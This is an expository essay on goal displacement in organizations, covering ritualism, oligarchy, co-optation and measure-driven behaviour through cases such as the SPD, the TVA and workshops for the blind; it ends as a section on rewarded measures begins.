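# Goal displacement in organizations: how procedures and measures replace original aims

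## What goal displacement is and how to recognize it

Goal displacement occurs when an organization stops pursuing its original aim and instead pursues something that began as a means to that aim: a rule, a measure of progress, or the organization's own survival. The idea goes back to Robert Michels, who argued in 1911 that the leaders of German socialist parties and unions came to care more about the strength of the organization than about its radical program. In 1940, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton made "displacement of goals" a central term in the study of bureaucracy. In *Organizations*, a 1968 encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, Charles Perrow called it "probably the most widely noted characteristic of organizational behavior".

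School grades are a familiar example. One purpose of a university is to pass knowledge from teachers to students, and grades help by motivating students and showing them how they are doing. But graduate schools, employers and parents see the grade and seldom the knowledge. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975, calls the result goal displacement. Fraternities keep files of old examinations and students buy term papers, which Kerr regards as rational responses to a system that rewards grades. He also describes a family who sued a teacher over a C in mathematics and proposed a B as a compromise, an offer that makes sense only if the grade is worth having regardless of what the boy knows.

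Goal displacement occurs when a means becomes the end, as when grades replace learning as the goal. Merton (1957) writes in *Social Theory and Social Structure* that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value", meaning that people come to want for its own sake something they first wanted for what it brings. Means and ends in an organization form a long chain. For example, a teacher sets an examination to produce a grade, the grade makes students study, and studying leaves them knowing something. Displacement has happened when an earlier step, such as the grade, governs decisions even where it no longer leads to a later one, such as learning.

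Goal displacement is hard to detect while pursuing the means still serves the end. A student who wants the grade and one who wants to learn both go to the library. Their conduct differs only when they can get the grade without learning, for instance when last year's examination is for sale and the lecturer is known to repeat questions. Good evidence of displacement therefore comes mostly from occasions when the means and the end conflict.

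The chain of means and ends also has no natural top. Perrow, writing in Blau and colleagues, points out that any end can serve as a means to a further end, so researchers can start at whatever point suits their study. Knowledge, for example, is a means to a career or a good life. A claim of displacement is therefore incomplete unless the researcher says which end counts as the aim and why.

### Official and operative goals

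Charles Perrow's *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) distinguishes official goals, which an organization states in its charter, annual reports and public claims, from operative goals, which outsiders can infer from what it funds, rewards and decides. Perrow argued that an organization's own account of its aims was not enough, and that researchers should look for the goals reflected in its operating policies.

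Official goals are vague on purpose. OpenStax's textbook section *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements* gives the example of a university that wants to be "the school of first choice", which is too vague to help a dean divide a budget. Kerr's example is "All Americans are entitled to health care", which offends almost nobody because it leaves out who pays and what other programs must give up. Operative goals include those details and lose supporters as a result. Some gap between official and operative goals is therefore normal and does not by itself show goal displacement.

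Perrow also traced operative goals to the task that matters most to an organization at a given time. Depending on its stage of growth and its technology, that task may be raising capital, winning acceptance, securing skills, or coordinating the work. The group that can perform it gains power, and that group's outlook then limits which goals the organization will pursue. Perrow's main illustration was the voluntary general hospital. In one hospital that he describes in Blau and colleagues, control passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators. The official statements changed only gradually over that time, so someone who read only the annual reports would have missed most of the change in operative goals, which was sharp. The hospital moved from serving poor Jewish patients to serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, gave research more weight against teaching, and started programs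 that competed with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided doing.

Researchers identify an organization's operative goals from officials' statements, employee questionnaires and observed behavior, among other kinds of evidence listed by Perrow, who warns that the choice among them affects the answer. *The Concept of Organizational Goal* (1973), a critical review of the field, held with more confidence that ordinary social science methods can establish which operative goals exist and how important each is. It also separated goals directed at the outside world from goals directed at the organization itself, which is useful for analyzing cases in which survival becomes the main goal.

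The strongest evidence of an organization's operative goals comes from choices that require it to give something up. Budgets are one source, since money spent on one program is unavailable for another. Promotions are a second. Kerr observes that universities say they value teaching but reward professors almost entirely for research and publications, so a lecturer can infer the operative goal from who gets promoted. Decisions about conflicting aims are a third source, since they show which aim the organization gave up when it could not serve both. Any of these can mislead when taken alone, because a budget line may grow when prices rise and a single promotion may reflect one manager's taste. When several sources agree over some years, the pattern is much harder to attribute to such causes.

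### What displacement is not

An organization may openly adopt a new aim after reaching the old one or finding it unreachable. Sociologists call this goal succession, and the standard example is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity that moved from polio to a range of other diseases. But Everyday Sociology Blog's *Goal Displacement* (2016) counts a charity's open move to birth defects as beneficial displacement. Management scholars often prefer the term "mission drift", which, as *Anchors Aweigh* observes, usually implies that the change is bad. Distinguishing succession from displacement is useful because donors and members who know about a change can argue with it or leave.

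Even so, whether the polio foundation's goal changed depends on which of its aims one treats as the goal. Perrow notes in Blau and colleagues that if the goal was research on disease, or the preservation of the foundation, then only the means had changed.

An organization can fail without displacing its goals. A clinic that spends every dollar on its patients and cures few of them has failed, but no other aim has replaced its original one. Researchers have often confused failure with displacement. Perrow complains that many supposed examples of displacement in the literature have nothing to do with goals. In his view, the organization had inflexible or inefficient means, or the researcher held it to an unrealistic standard. A researcher who expects prisons to reform every inmate, for example, will find displacement in all of them. Perrow's complaint implies that the older literature overstates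 how common displacement is, and that anyone alleging it must show what the organization pursued instead.

Fraud for private gain is usually easier to distinguish from goal displacement. When a treasurer steals from a charity, the charity's policies are still directed at its aim, and his colleagues call the police once they find out. In displacement, the policies themselves, or the habits of people who think they are doing their jobs, serve a different goal. Private interest can still play a part, and the dictionary entry *goals-displacement* notes that the substitute goals frequently serve employees. The difficult cases are those that Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, call organizational cheating. An official who falsifies figures so that the agency meets its target is dishonest, but the case belongs with displacement because the dishonesty serves the target.

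Finally, the stated goal may never have been the real one. Kerr lists hypocrisy among the causes of apparently foolish reward systems, citing the election of judges as his example. In many American jurisdictions, defense attorneys largely fund judges' campaigns and the law bars prosecutors from contributing, yet the candidates promise to be tough on crime. If those who set the rules are content with lenient judges, the system works as intended and there was no goal to displace. Distinguishing this from displacement requires evidence that the organization spent money or gave something up for its stated goal in its early years.

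### Why intangible goals are more exposed

An intangible goal is one whose attainment people cannot readily observe or agree upon. Warner and Havens (1968) connected such goals with displacement in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*. For example, an agency that exists to prevent workplace discrimination can count its inspections but not the acts of discrimination that never took place. Bohte and Meier describe this situation as common in public agencies, where evaluators look at outputs such as inspections or solved criminal cases because the final social outcome is so hard to judge. Inspectors then have a reason to carry out more inspections whether or not discrimination falls, and they have no equally clear figure to show them when the extra inspections are not reducing it.

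Goal displacement is corrected sooner when the goal is tangible. If a ferry company cancels crossings to improve its punctuality figures, its passengers will complain. Kerr similarly argues that within organizations, simple, quantifiable standards may work in highly predictable areas but are likely to cause goal displacement elsewhere. Disagreement about goals also contributes, because board members who cannot agree on what success would look like may still agree on a procedure or a number, and then supervise that instead.

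This is a good reason to expect intangible goals to be displaced more often than tangible ones. Finding out how much more often would require comparing organizations with tangible goals to those with intangible goals, using one standard of displacement. That comparison is difficult because the vagueness that makes displacement more likely also makes it harder to detect. When nobody can tell whether an agency is achieving its purpose, a critic can allege displacement and the director can deny it, with little evidence on either side.

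### Five questions for any case

The distinctions above reduce to a handful of questions:

- What was the aim, and what shows that the organization once acted on it?
- What replaced it?
- By which mechanism did the replacement come about?
- Who noticed, and when?
- What evidence would have shown that no displacement had occurred?

Finney and McGranahan (1972), in *Community Support and Goal Displacement in a Poor People's Cooperative Farm*, studied a vegetable farm from the American War on Poverty. It was in one of the poorest counties of the Deep South, which they call Cotton County. Staff of a federally funded health center organized the farm in 1968, after finding that many of their patients were short of food. Its aim was to reduce malnutrition and give its members paid work, and it acted on that aim. In interviews in 1971, 70 percent of respondents said they had received food from the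 farm in at least one year, and 36 percent said someone in the household had worked there for pay.

Production for large commercial buyers became more important. The researchers traced the shift through annual budgets, wages and the acreage under different crops. They call the displacement partial and describe it as a trend.

Finney and McGranahan attribute the change to pressures from outside the farm. The federal grant was to last only about three years. The founders had counted on local people to supply labor, buy vegetables and volunteer their time, but too little of that help came, so the farm had to sell to distant markets to survive. Finney and McGranahan contrast this explanation with the tradition of Michels and Merton, which looks for causes within the organization. They find no sign that self-serving leaders or a bureaucratic mentality drove the change.

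It is less clear who noticed the shift. The two outside researchers documented it, but the members had mixed views of it. When members had to choose between member welfare and business self-sufficiency on four questions, their answers split about equally. They were more willing to give up low food prices than the chance of paid work.

Most accounts of displacement neglect the last question, whether the original aim actually lost ground. If spending on members' wages and the acreage used to grow their food had held steady while commercial sales grew, the sales would have been paying for the welfare program, as the founders hoped, and there would have been no displacement. The researchers concede that their budget figures may exaggerate the fall in field workers' earnings, because the acreage of hand-harvested crops rose substantially between 1968 and 1972. They also acknowledge that commercial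 self-sufficiency was among the farm's goals from the start, so they describe the change as a new order of priorities among several goals. This claim is weaker than the word "displacement" suggests, but better supported. The farm also limits the argument that goals are displaced because they are intangible, since its original aim lost ground even though vegetables and paid hours are easy to count.

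Scarce money caused goal displacement in Cotton County, but it can also happen in other ways. Officials trained to follow a procedure strictly may keep following it after losing sight of its purpose, which is called ritualism. Leaders may protect an organization's survival and growth at the expense of the program that justified it. When pay or funding depends on a measure, people shift their effort toward what is measured. Some resort to gaming, knowingly raising the number in ways that do not serve the aim. Others come to sincerely treat the measure as the aim, which researchers call surrogation. Decoupling occurs when a formal policy stays in force but daily practice differs from it, or when staff follow the policy faithfully but it does not produce the promised result. In the normalization of deviance, people under schedule and cost pressure gradually accept a known departure from a safety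 standard because no disaster has followed yet.

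## How following rules becomes an end in itself

Robert Merton's 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality" is the classic account of ritualism. The German sociologist Max Weber had described bureaucracy as a system of ranked offices, general rules and salaried experts, and had focused on what it does well. Merton argued that the arrangements that make bureaucracy precise and reliable also make it fail in a particular way.

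Merton's argument has four steps. First, a bureaucracy needs reliable conduct. A tax office with a thousand clerks, for example, works only if they all treat the same return in the same way. Second, to get reliable conduct, the organization cultivates devotion to rules. Merton thought discipline works only when strong feelings support it, including a sense of duty and a keen sense of the limits of one's authority. Third, officials transfer those feelings from the organization's aims to the details of the rules, which they come to treat as absolute. Fourth, a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, and officials apply the rule anyway, defeating its purpose. In this account, the failure comes from the same training that lets the office handle ordinary cases well, not from laziness or corruption.

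The third step needs the most explanation, because people can respect a rule without valuing it for its own sake. Merton argues that bureaucracies instill more devotion to rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The extra devotion keeps officials following the rules under pressure, but it also leads them to apply a rule where it does harm. Merton did not measure how much devotion officials felt or how much their work required, so this surplus is a hypothesis.

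Career incentives reinforce the effect. Promotion by seniority, pensions and regular raises reward disciplined conduct, and an official who expects thirty more years in the same office has reason to avoid any decision that someone could later call irregular. Merton thought these incentives produce timidity and conservatism as well as discipline. Seniority also reduces competition between colleagues, who develop strong group loyalty and may use it to defend their interests against clients and elected superiors. Merton cites a report that officials who feel slighted by a newly elected superior withhold information, which leads the superior to make mistakes.

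Merton also uses Thorstein Veblen's term "trained incapacity" for abilities that become blind spots when circumstances change. He gives the example of chickens that have learned to come for food at the sound of a bell, which the farmer can also ring to gather them for slaughter. An official with a trained incapacity does not notice that a case is unusual, while one who is devoted to the rules may notice and apply the rules anyway. Merton traces both failings to the structure of bureaucracy.

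### The Bernt Balchen case

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who was Admiral Byrd's pilot on the flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared his intention to become an American citizen in 1927. The law required five years of continuous residence, and the authorities held that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his. He had traveled on a ship flying the American flag and stayed at Little America, in a region subject to an American claim. The naturalization bureau replied that it could not assume Little America was American soil, because that would trespass on international questions outside its authority.

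The case fits the four steps fairly well. Naturalization officials need a residence rule they can apply in the same way to every applicant. Their devotion to rules shows in the bureau's concern for the limits of its authority. They treated the five-year residence requirement as absolute, although its purpose was presumably to establish a lasting attachment to the country. The rule's drafters had probably not imagined an applicant who left the United States to serve on an American expedition, so the rule excluded a man who seemed to meet its purpose.

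Balchen's case is better evidence for the fourth step than for the third. The refusal does not show how the officials felt about the rule, because officials who thought the outcome absurd but could not waive the requirement would have sent the same reply. The bureau's reason was also sensible, since few governments would want a citizenship office to settle a territorial claim in Antarctica. To show that the officials valued the rule for its own sake, Merton would have needed evidence that they could lawfully have helped Balchen but declined to.

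### Ritualism in Merton's typology

*Social Structure and Anomie* (Merton, 1938), published two years before the essay on bureaucracy, lists ritualism as one of five ways people respond to the goals their society promotes and the means it approves.

| Response | Society's goals | Approved means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | accepts | accepts |
| Innovation | accepts | drops |
| Ritualism | drops | accepts |
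| Retreatism | drops | drops |
| Rebellion | replaces | replaces |

Merton's 1938 paper is mainly about innovation, the pursuit of accepted goals by disapproved means, such as seeking wealth through fraud or organized vice. Ritualists keep to the approved conduct without pursuing the goal. According to Merton, an individual may give up a goal as out of reach but go on obeying rules he has thoroughly absorbed. A group may also forget why it began an activity and continue it for its own sake, and Merton cites the bureaucrat as an example of this.

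The 1940 essay develops only the explanation that people forget the purpose of rules, but discouragement can produce ritualism in organizations too. A caseworker who no longer believes she can find jobs for her clients may still complete every form. In a footnote, Merton adds that ritualists may maintain that their actions still serve the original purpose. An official's sincere statement that a procedure helps the public is therefore weak evidence against ritualism.

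### Insecurity and group strategy

In his 1955 study of American government offices, Peter Blau traced ritualism to insecurity. Anxious officials, he argued, cling to rules for protection, while secure officials adapt more easily. This seems to contradict Merton, who counted secure tenure and pensions among the sources of rigid conduct. The two views are compatible if what matters is how an official can lose that security. An official can use his judgment if honest mistakes don't endanger his pension, but he has a strong reason to follow the rule if he could lose it over a single irregular decision.

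The sociologist Michel Crozier argues that old-fashioned clerks followed instructions to the letter partly to protect themselves from harsh treatment if they made a mistake. He offers this as a historical interpretation in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, part of his 1964 study of two French state organizations, and presents no data on such clerks.

Crozier's own case studies test Merton's theory more directly. In the organizations he calls the Clerical Agency and the Industrial Monopoly, detailed rules governed the work, competitive examinations governed promotion between the main categories of staff, and seniority decided most of the rest. If Merton was right, ritualism should have been widespread. But Crozier found that most lower supervisors in the Monopoly had withdrawn. They rarely held strong opinions and took no pride in any part of their work, including the administrative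 duties that nobody else interfered with. Only a few old-timers remained ritualists. In the Clerical Agency, the few zealous conformists were supervisors who could expect further promotion, and they cared about productivity and quality, which were management's own goals.

Crozier thought that strict rules and seniority produce ritualism only when combined with pressure from colleagues. When each rank is isolated from the others and its members can advance only as a group, they gain by insisting that their task is an end in itself and that nobody outside the rank may change how they do it. Ritualism then improves an employee's standing, whereas in a more open organization it hurts him because his prospects depend on working with other groups and understanding larger goals. Crozier adds that many large private firms regulate tasks in detail without much ritualism, though he gives no figures.

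Work-to-rule strikes show that outward conduct can be misleading. Crozier reports that French public employees repeatedly brought their organizations to a standstill by following every regulation to the letter. They knew that literal obedience would defeat the purpose of the rules and were counting on it, though an observer who saw only their conduct might call them ritualists.

### Why failed rules lead to more rules

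Crozier also identified two questions that Merton had left open. Why do organizations keep rigid rules if those rules bring poor results? And why do organizations not get steadily worse if every failure prompts more control?

Crozier's explanation starts with the fear of favoritism. To keep personal influence out of decisions, a bureaucracy passes them up to senior officials whom the affected staff and clients cannot pressure. These officials lack firsthand knowledge of the problems, while the field officers who have it lack the power to act. When a rule produces a bad result, senior officials can respond only by writing more detailed rules and centralizing further. Field staff do not ask for more discretion, because the rules protect them from their superiors. The failure of a rule therefore creates pressure to make it, in Crozier's words, "more complete, more precise, and more binding".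 The new rule fits unusual cases no better, so the process repeats.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly rejects a claimant with two part-time jobs because its form has space for only one employer. A clerk with discretion would write the second employer in the margin. In the kind of office Crozier describes, the claimant's complaint goes to headquarters, which issues a supplementary form and tells clerks to reject any claim without it. The next claimant with unusual circumstances then has to complete two forms, neither of which fits their case.

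Crozier held that failures reinforce the circle only until the problems become too serious to ignore. Senior officials then impose a reform on the whole organization at once, including the parts that had no serious trouble. Long stable periods alternate with short crises, and the reforms often increase centralization. He acknowledged that his data were specifically French and attributed part of the pattern to a French dislike of depending on a superior's personal favor. His two cases show how such a circle can work but not how common it is elsewhere.

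### Who makes the rule and whom it serves

Merton wrote about rules in general, while Gouldner (1954), in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, studied a single factory with its own mine and found that people responded differently to different rules. The factory's earlier management had been indulgent, with few rules that it seldom enforced. A new manager, whom Gouldner calls Peel, then added rules, supervised workers more closely and stopped letting injured workers recuperate in the sample room.

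Gouldner distinguished three patterns. In a mock bureaucracy, managers and workers both ignore a rule, usually because someone outside imposed it and it means nothing to them (Talking About Organizations, *Patterns of Bureaucracy*). In a representative bureaucracy, both sides accept the rule and expect each other to follow it. In a punishment-centered bureaucracy, one side uses the rule to force the other to comply. *Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) illustrates these patterns with, respectively, no-smoking rules in the 1950s, safety rules, and rules against taking company property for personal use.

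These patterns limit when Merton's third step, in which people become attached to a rule, can occur. Workers have no attachment to a rule that everyone ignores. Under a punitive rule, they may comply only as far as they must. Crozier notes that supervisors and workers in Gouldner's factory both used such rules for bargaining, since each side could insist on a rule or let it lapse. Attachment is most likely where both sides accept a rule because they understand its purpose, and this should also help them see when the rule does not fit. But that understanding can fade after the people who agreed on the rule have left, and safety paperwork often outlasts its usefulness for this reason.

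Adler and Borys doubt that shared or conflicting interests determine which pattern a rule follows. They think the causation often runs the other way, so a badly designed rule could itself turn managers and workers against each other. They distinguish enabling rules, which help employees master their tasks, from coercive rules, which management uses to extract effort and compliance. A pilot's checklist is plausibly an enabling rule, since it is strict but gives the pilot useful information.

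### Whether bureaucracies make people rigid

Rules are too common to explain rigidity by themselves. Adler and Borys cite surveys in which 80 percent of employees worked in establishments with rules and procedures manuals. The studies they review found different effects. In an electronics firm and a radio station, more written rules went with more stress and less innovation. Among technical professionals, formal procedures reduced feelings of alienation on balance, mainly by making clear what the job required. A 1991 meta-analysis found that formal rules went with less innovation in most studies of service and nonprofit organizations, but with more innovation in manufacturing and for-profit firms. This difference is consistent with rules doing more harm where results are hard to observe, although the studies measured innovation rather than goal displacement.

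Melvin Kohn's 1971 survey of employed American men contradicts the stereotype of the rigid bureaucrat. Kohn reported that men in bureaucratic organizations were somewhat more open to change than other men. His wider research on work and values used a representative sample of more than three thousand American men, according to *The intergenerational reproduction of self-direction at work*. The research focused on how complex a man's work was, how closely his superiors supervised him and how routine his tasks were.

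Kohn (1976), in *Occupational structure and alienation*, found that close supervision, simple work and repetitive work had an appreciable direct effect on feelings such as powerlessness, while ownership and rank had only an indirect effect. Kohn and Schooler, in *Occupational Experience and Psychological Functioning*, found that the complexity of men's work affected their psychological functioning much more than the reverse, which suggests that the link is not mainly due to inflexible people choosing simple jobs. These findings support Merton's premise that a job shapes the person who does it, but they point to close supervision and simple, repetitive work as the causes, and a large bureaucracy may have little of either. Kohn's surveys also measured general attitudes, and a man who welcomes change in general may still turn away an applicant over a missing form.

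### When a rule displaces its purpose

Merton's fourth step is the strongest, because no set of general rules can anticipate every case. His claim that officials come to love the rules has much weaker support, and fear of blame, discouragement or group interest can produce the same conduct. Officials may also see the problem clearly, although Merton thought they seldom fully realize it. Leaders interviewed for *Between acceptance and change* complained of regulation that "misses the point" and of a "data graveyard" of documentation that perhaps nobody uses. They also valued some procedures for providing clarity, so they were judging rules by their effects.

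Ritualism is most likely when officials face blame for breaking a rule but not for bad results from obeying it. It is also more likely when they cannot see those results, when the people who could change the rule are far from the cases, and when colleagues gain by defending the procedure. Researchers could test how much of the remaining rigidity comes from Merton's transfer of feeling by giving officials cases in which a rule plainly defeats its purpose, the authority to depart from it, and a credible promise of no penalty. Merton's theory predicts that many would still apply the rule, and Blau's that most would set it aside.

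## How survival and growth take the place of the purpose

An organization can pursue its purpose only while it exists, and to exist it needs members, money and allies. Suppose a tenants' association depends on a grant from the city. The officer who knows how to win the grant becomes hard to replace, and her colleagues start deferring to her on other matters. When the association considers suing the city over unsafe housing, she warns that the city would cut the grant, and the association sends a letter instead. Everyone has acted in good faith, since the association can't help tenants if it can't pay its own rent. But if it decides every such case the same way, keeping the grant has become its operative goal.

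### Michels and the German Social Democrats

Robert Michels described this process in the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), the first socialist party in the world with a million members. He was an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). The party's leaders spoke of revolution but acted cautiously. The encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert* reports that the failure of a miners' strike in the Ruhr in 1905 made this contrast clear to him. In 1907 he published a long comparison of what socialists said about war and the general strike with what they did.

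Michels (1970), in *Oligarchy*, an abridgment of his 1911 book *Political Parties*, begins by explaining that workers must organize because a single worker is defenseless against an employer. But ten thousand members cannot meet regularly in one place, so they have to delegate. At first they control their delegates closely. Among Italian farm workers, for example, a representative needed written authority signed by every member before he could begin wage negotiations. As the work comes to include law, budgets and parliamentary procedure, it requires skills that people with other full-time jobs have no time to learn. The organization therefore hires salaried officials, who gain power over the members because the members cannot easily replace them.

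These officials also have more to lose than their predecessors. In the early days of German socialism, a local representative kept his ordinary job and received little or no pay from the party. By 1910 party work was a career, and the SPD had opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Michels reports that of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 found jobs in it directly after the course, and 40 had to return to manual labor. He adds that those who failed to get a post tended to resent the party.

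Michels then argued that oligarchy, or rule by a few, changes the organization's goal. A party with funds, newspapers, offices and many employees will avoid any bold act that might provoke the state into destroying them, so preserving the organization replaces revolution as the goal. The party's relations with the trade unions fit this account. The unions had large memberships and strike funds to protect, and the party in effect agreed at its 1906 Mannheim congress not to call a political mass strike without the unions' consent.

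Yet the SPD's caution could also have been good strategy. German law had banned socialist organizations from 1878 to 1890, and a suppressed party could not have brought about socialism. The caution may also have come from competing in elections. Michels himself thought that a party seeking an electoral majority could not follow a revolutionary policy, which would be true even if its members fully controlled their leaders. The best evidence for his theory would be a case where leaders refused bold action that was likely to succeed because they wanted to protect the party, but historians can seldom establish that a revolution would have succeeded.

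*Michels, Robert* also criticizes Michels for using "oligarchy" to mean ten different things, including professional leadership, centralized authority and goal displacement. These can occur separately. A small ruling group may hold to the founding aim more firmly than the members do, and a democratic membership may vote to abandon it. Entrenched leaders are therefore weak evidence of goal displacement.

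### What supporters receive in return

Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson's 1961 theory of incentives helps explain why some organizations change their aims easily while others split over them. They reasoned that people contribute to an organization only if they get something in return, and that executives care most about keeping those rewards coming. The rewards may be material, such as wages; "solidary", meaning the company, status and enjoyment that come with belonging; or "purposive", meaning the satisfaction of advancing a cause.

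A carriage maker can switch to making cars without losing its workers if it still pays them. A social club can drop one charity for another as long as its members enjoy each other's company. An organization whose supporters joined for a cause is much less free to change its purpose, because they may leave if it does.

The risk of losing supporters should partly protect organizations with a strong mission from goal displacement. But supporters respond to what they believe the organization is doing. When its goal is intangible, they may go on believing they are advancing the cause long after the work has changed. Leaders can also attract people with other rewards, until few of those who remain would leave if the organization abandoned the cause.

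### The Townsend clubs

The Townsend movement is an example of the second gap. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a California physician, proposed that the federal government pay $200 a month to retired Americans over sixty, who would have to spend it within the month. Clubs supporting the plan spread across the country. But Congress created Social Security in 1935, and wartime prosperity undermined the argument that the country needed the pensions to end the Depression.

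Sheldon Messinger's 1955 study examined what the Townsend organization did as it lost most of its members. Its leaders put more effort into raising money, partly by selling health products under the Townsend name. The clubs attracted people with card games and other recreation. The pension plan remained the official goal. Messinger concluded that leaders of a declining movement tend to turn from pursuing its values to maintaining its structure.

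His evidence is good on what replaced the aim, since it concerns how the organization used its time and money, but weaker on whether the change harmed the aim. By the 1950s Congress was very unlikely to adopt the plan, so members who spent an evening playing cards may not have hurt its chances. The movement also declined before the displacement, so displacement did not cause its failure. The leaders could have disbanded, or openly taken up another cause as the March of Dimes did after polio, but they kept the old cause as the stated reason for an organization that now did other things.

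### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Growing organizations can also trade away part of their purpose. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Private power companies opposed it, and many local people distrusted a federal agency. The TVA responded with a "grass roots" policy of working through the valley's existing institutions.

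Philip Selznick studied the results in the early 1940s by interviewing staff and reading the agency's files, and published his findings in 1949 as *TVA and the Grass Roots*. The TVA had handed much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which sent advisers to farmers. The colleges and extension services had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence.

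The outsiders gained real influence over policy. Selznick traced several changes to the agricultural group inside the TVA:

- The agency sided with the colleges against the Farm Security Administration, a New Deal agency that helped tenants and poor farmers.
- It opposed the work of the federal Soil Conservation Service in the valley.
- It gave up its early policy of buying a wide strip of land around its reservoirs for public use, and bought much less.
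- It gave Black farmers and the colleges that served them little part in the program.

This is stronger evidence than a list of allies who sat on committees, because on each point the TVA had to choose between its allies and the public purposes that many of its own staff supported. Selznick also distinguished this informal sharing of power from formal co-optation, in which an organization gives outsiders seats and public responsibility but keeps the decisions. Formal co-optation mostly brings legitimacy, while the informal kind is more likely to change the goal, since allies who can do serious damage will expect substantial concessions.

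Whether the TVA as a whole displaced its goal depends on which aim one examines. The farm program moved toward wealthier farmers, but those farmers' organizations helped defend the agency in Congress, and its electricity program flourished. A reader who considers cheap power the main aim could call the bargain a success. *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the agency's rise from a wartime munitions plant to the country's largest electric utility, emphasizes conflict within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". On that reading, the TVA's course depended heavily on who won particular fights, so "the need to survive" is too impersonal an explanation.

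### Workshops for the blind

In the TVA case, the agency's supporters and the poorest people it might have served were different groups. Robert Scott found a similar division in his 1967 study of American workshops for the blind. Early workshops aimed to train blind people for jobs in ordinary industry, but few employers would hire them, so the workshops became long-term employers. In 1938 the Wagner-O'Day Act required federal agencies to buy certain goods from workshops for the blind, which gave the workshops a large and steady customer.

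The workshops now had orders to fill, and their managers needed productive workers. A manager served the workshop's original purpose by placing his best broom maker with a private firm, or by admitting someone who was old or had a second disability, but either choice reduced output. The workshops' production goals displaced their service goals. Scott argued that workshops came to prefer and keep the most efficient blind workers, although these were the people most likely to manage in ordinary jobs.

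This case is particularly clear because the means and the end required opposite decisions about the same person. It also shows that prosperity, like hardship, can displace a goal. The cooperative farm in Cotton County turned to commercial buyers because its grant was running out, whereas the workshops changed after Congress guaranteed them a market. The strength of the case depends on how many skilled workers could have found outside jobs. Where private employers refused to hire them, the workshops served them by keeping them on.

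### Precarious values

Some aims are displaced more easily because nobody in a strong position defends them. Burton Clark called these "precarious values" in a 1956 study of adult education in Los Angeles public schools. He held that a value is precarious when it is not clearly defined, when the officials responsible for it lack established standing, or when the surrounding population does not accept it.

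Adult education met these conditions. Educators disagreed about what it was for, and the adult schools were marginal within a system built for children. State funding depended on attendance, so administrators opened classes that would fill and closed those that did not. Clark called this an "enrollment economy". A popular class in cake decorating covered its costs. A principal who wanted to teach civics to eight people had no accepted standard to justify the class. Classes like cake decorating made the schools an easy target for legislators looking for savings, which left administrators even more anxious to show high attendance.

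Unlike Michels's entrenched oligarchs, who protected their power, the administrators in Clark's account gave way to demand because their position was weak. A hospital can refuse a popular but useless treatment because doctors have professional standards, licenses and public respect. The adult schools had nothing comparable, so the public's preferences largely decided what they taught. But responding to students is also part of a school's job, and an administrator could reasonably have said that adults know what they want to learn. Because adult education had no clear definition, it was easier for Clark to show that enrollment drove the program than to show what had been lost as a result.

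### The evidence against an iron law

Michels claimed to have found a law, "Who says organization, says oligarchy," and predicted that even the most revolutionary party would become conservative. Most of his evidence came from the SPD, with examples from other socialist parties and unions. *Michels, Robert* points out that working-class organizations of that time were especially prone to oligarchy, because their members had little education or access to information and leaders who had gained a middle-class position found it hard to return to the factory. Jacobin accepts that professional functionaries tend to gain control of large parties, but considers the "iron law" seriously flawed.

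Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied an exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented American printers, had two permanent parties that competed for office, and members regularly voted their leaders out. Printers earned good wages, so a defeated officer could return to his trade without losing much income or status. Printers also spent much of their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders did not control, where they learned about union affairs and could organize an opposition. These conditions were unusual, and the book's conclusion was pessimistic about democracy in most other unions. Its findings concern oligarchy more than goals, since a union can hold honest elections and still give up its original aims for a comfortable routine.

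Voss and Sherman (2000), in *Breaking the iron law of oligarchy*, test the claim about goals more directly. American unions had long seemed a standard example of organizations whose aims and tactics grow conservative. Many local unions had stopped recruiting and mainly served their existing members. Voss and Sherman compared locals in northern California and found that some had begun using disruptive tactics to recruit new workers. In these locals, a political crisis had brought in new leaders, some of whom had been activists outside the labor movement, and the national union had pressed for change. The Scholars Strategy Network (2013) brief on this research calls the shift difficult but achievable.

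These results show that Michels's law has exceptions, but they don't refute the tendency he described. The locals changed after newcomers had displaced or bypassed the people in charge, roughly as he would have expected. *Democracy, Militancy, and Union Revitalization, The DeMReV Model of Union Renewal* (2018) likewise observes that entrenched union leaders tend to oppose reform. *Revitalizing union democracy* argues that oligarchy in American unions also depends on American labor law, so legislators could make it more or less likely.

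### When survival displaces purpose

Every organization needs support, so whether its goals change depends more on who provides that support than on the need itself. In the TVA and the workshops, the money, orders or political protection came from people other than those the program was supposed to help, and these supporters could reward the organization for neglecting its intended beneficiaries. The danger is greatest when one supporter provides most of what an organization needs and could withdraw it quickly. An organization with several independent sources of income can risk offending one of them.

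What the staff would lose also matters. A printer who lost a union election still had a trade, while an SPD official might have to return to manual labor. People with good alternatives can risk the organization for its purpose, or resign and say why. Those who stay need a group with the standing to defend the aim, such as a rival party, a respected profession or a parent body that can intervene.

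A threat to survival can push an organization back toward its original aim. For decades, American union locals could support themselves on the dues of existing members, and recruiting nonunion workers was an expensive risk. As membership fell, some leaders concluded that their unions would not survive unless they organized new workers, which was also what unions had been founded to do. Other locals faced the same decline but kept to their routine. Voss and Sherman attribute much of the difference to leaders whose experience in other movements led them to see the decline as a reason to change, and who knew other tactics.

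## How rewarding a measure draws effort away from the aim

The Los Angeles adult schools filled their timetables with popular classes because the state paid them by attendance. Supervisors who judge individual employees by a number put similar pressure on them.

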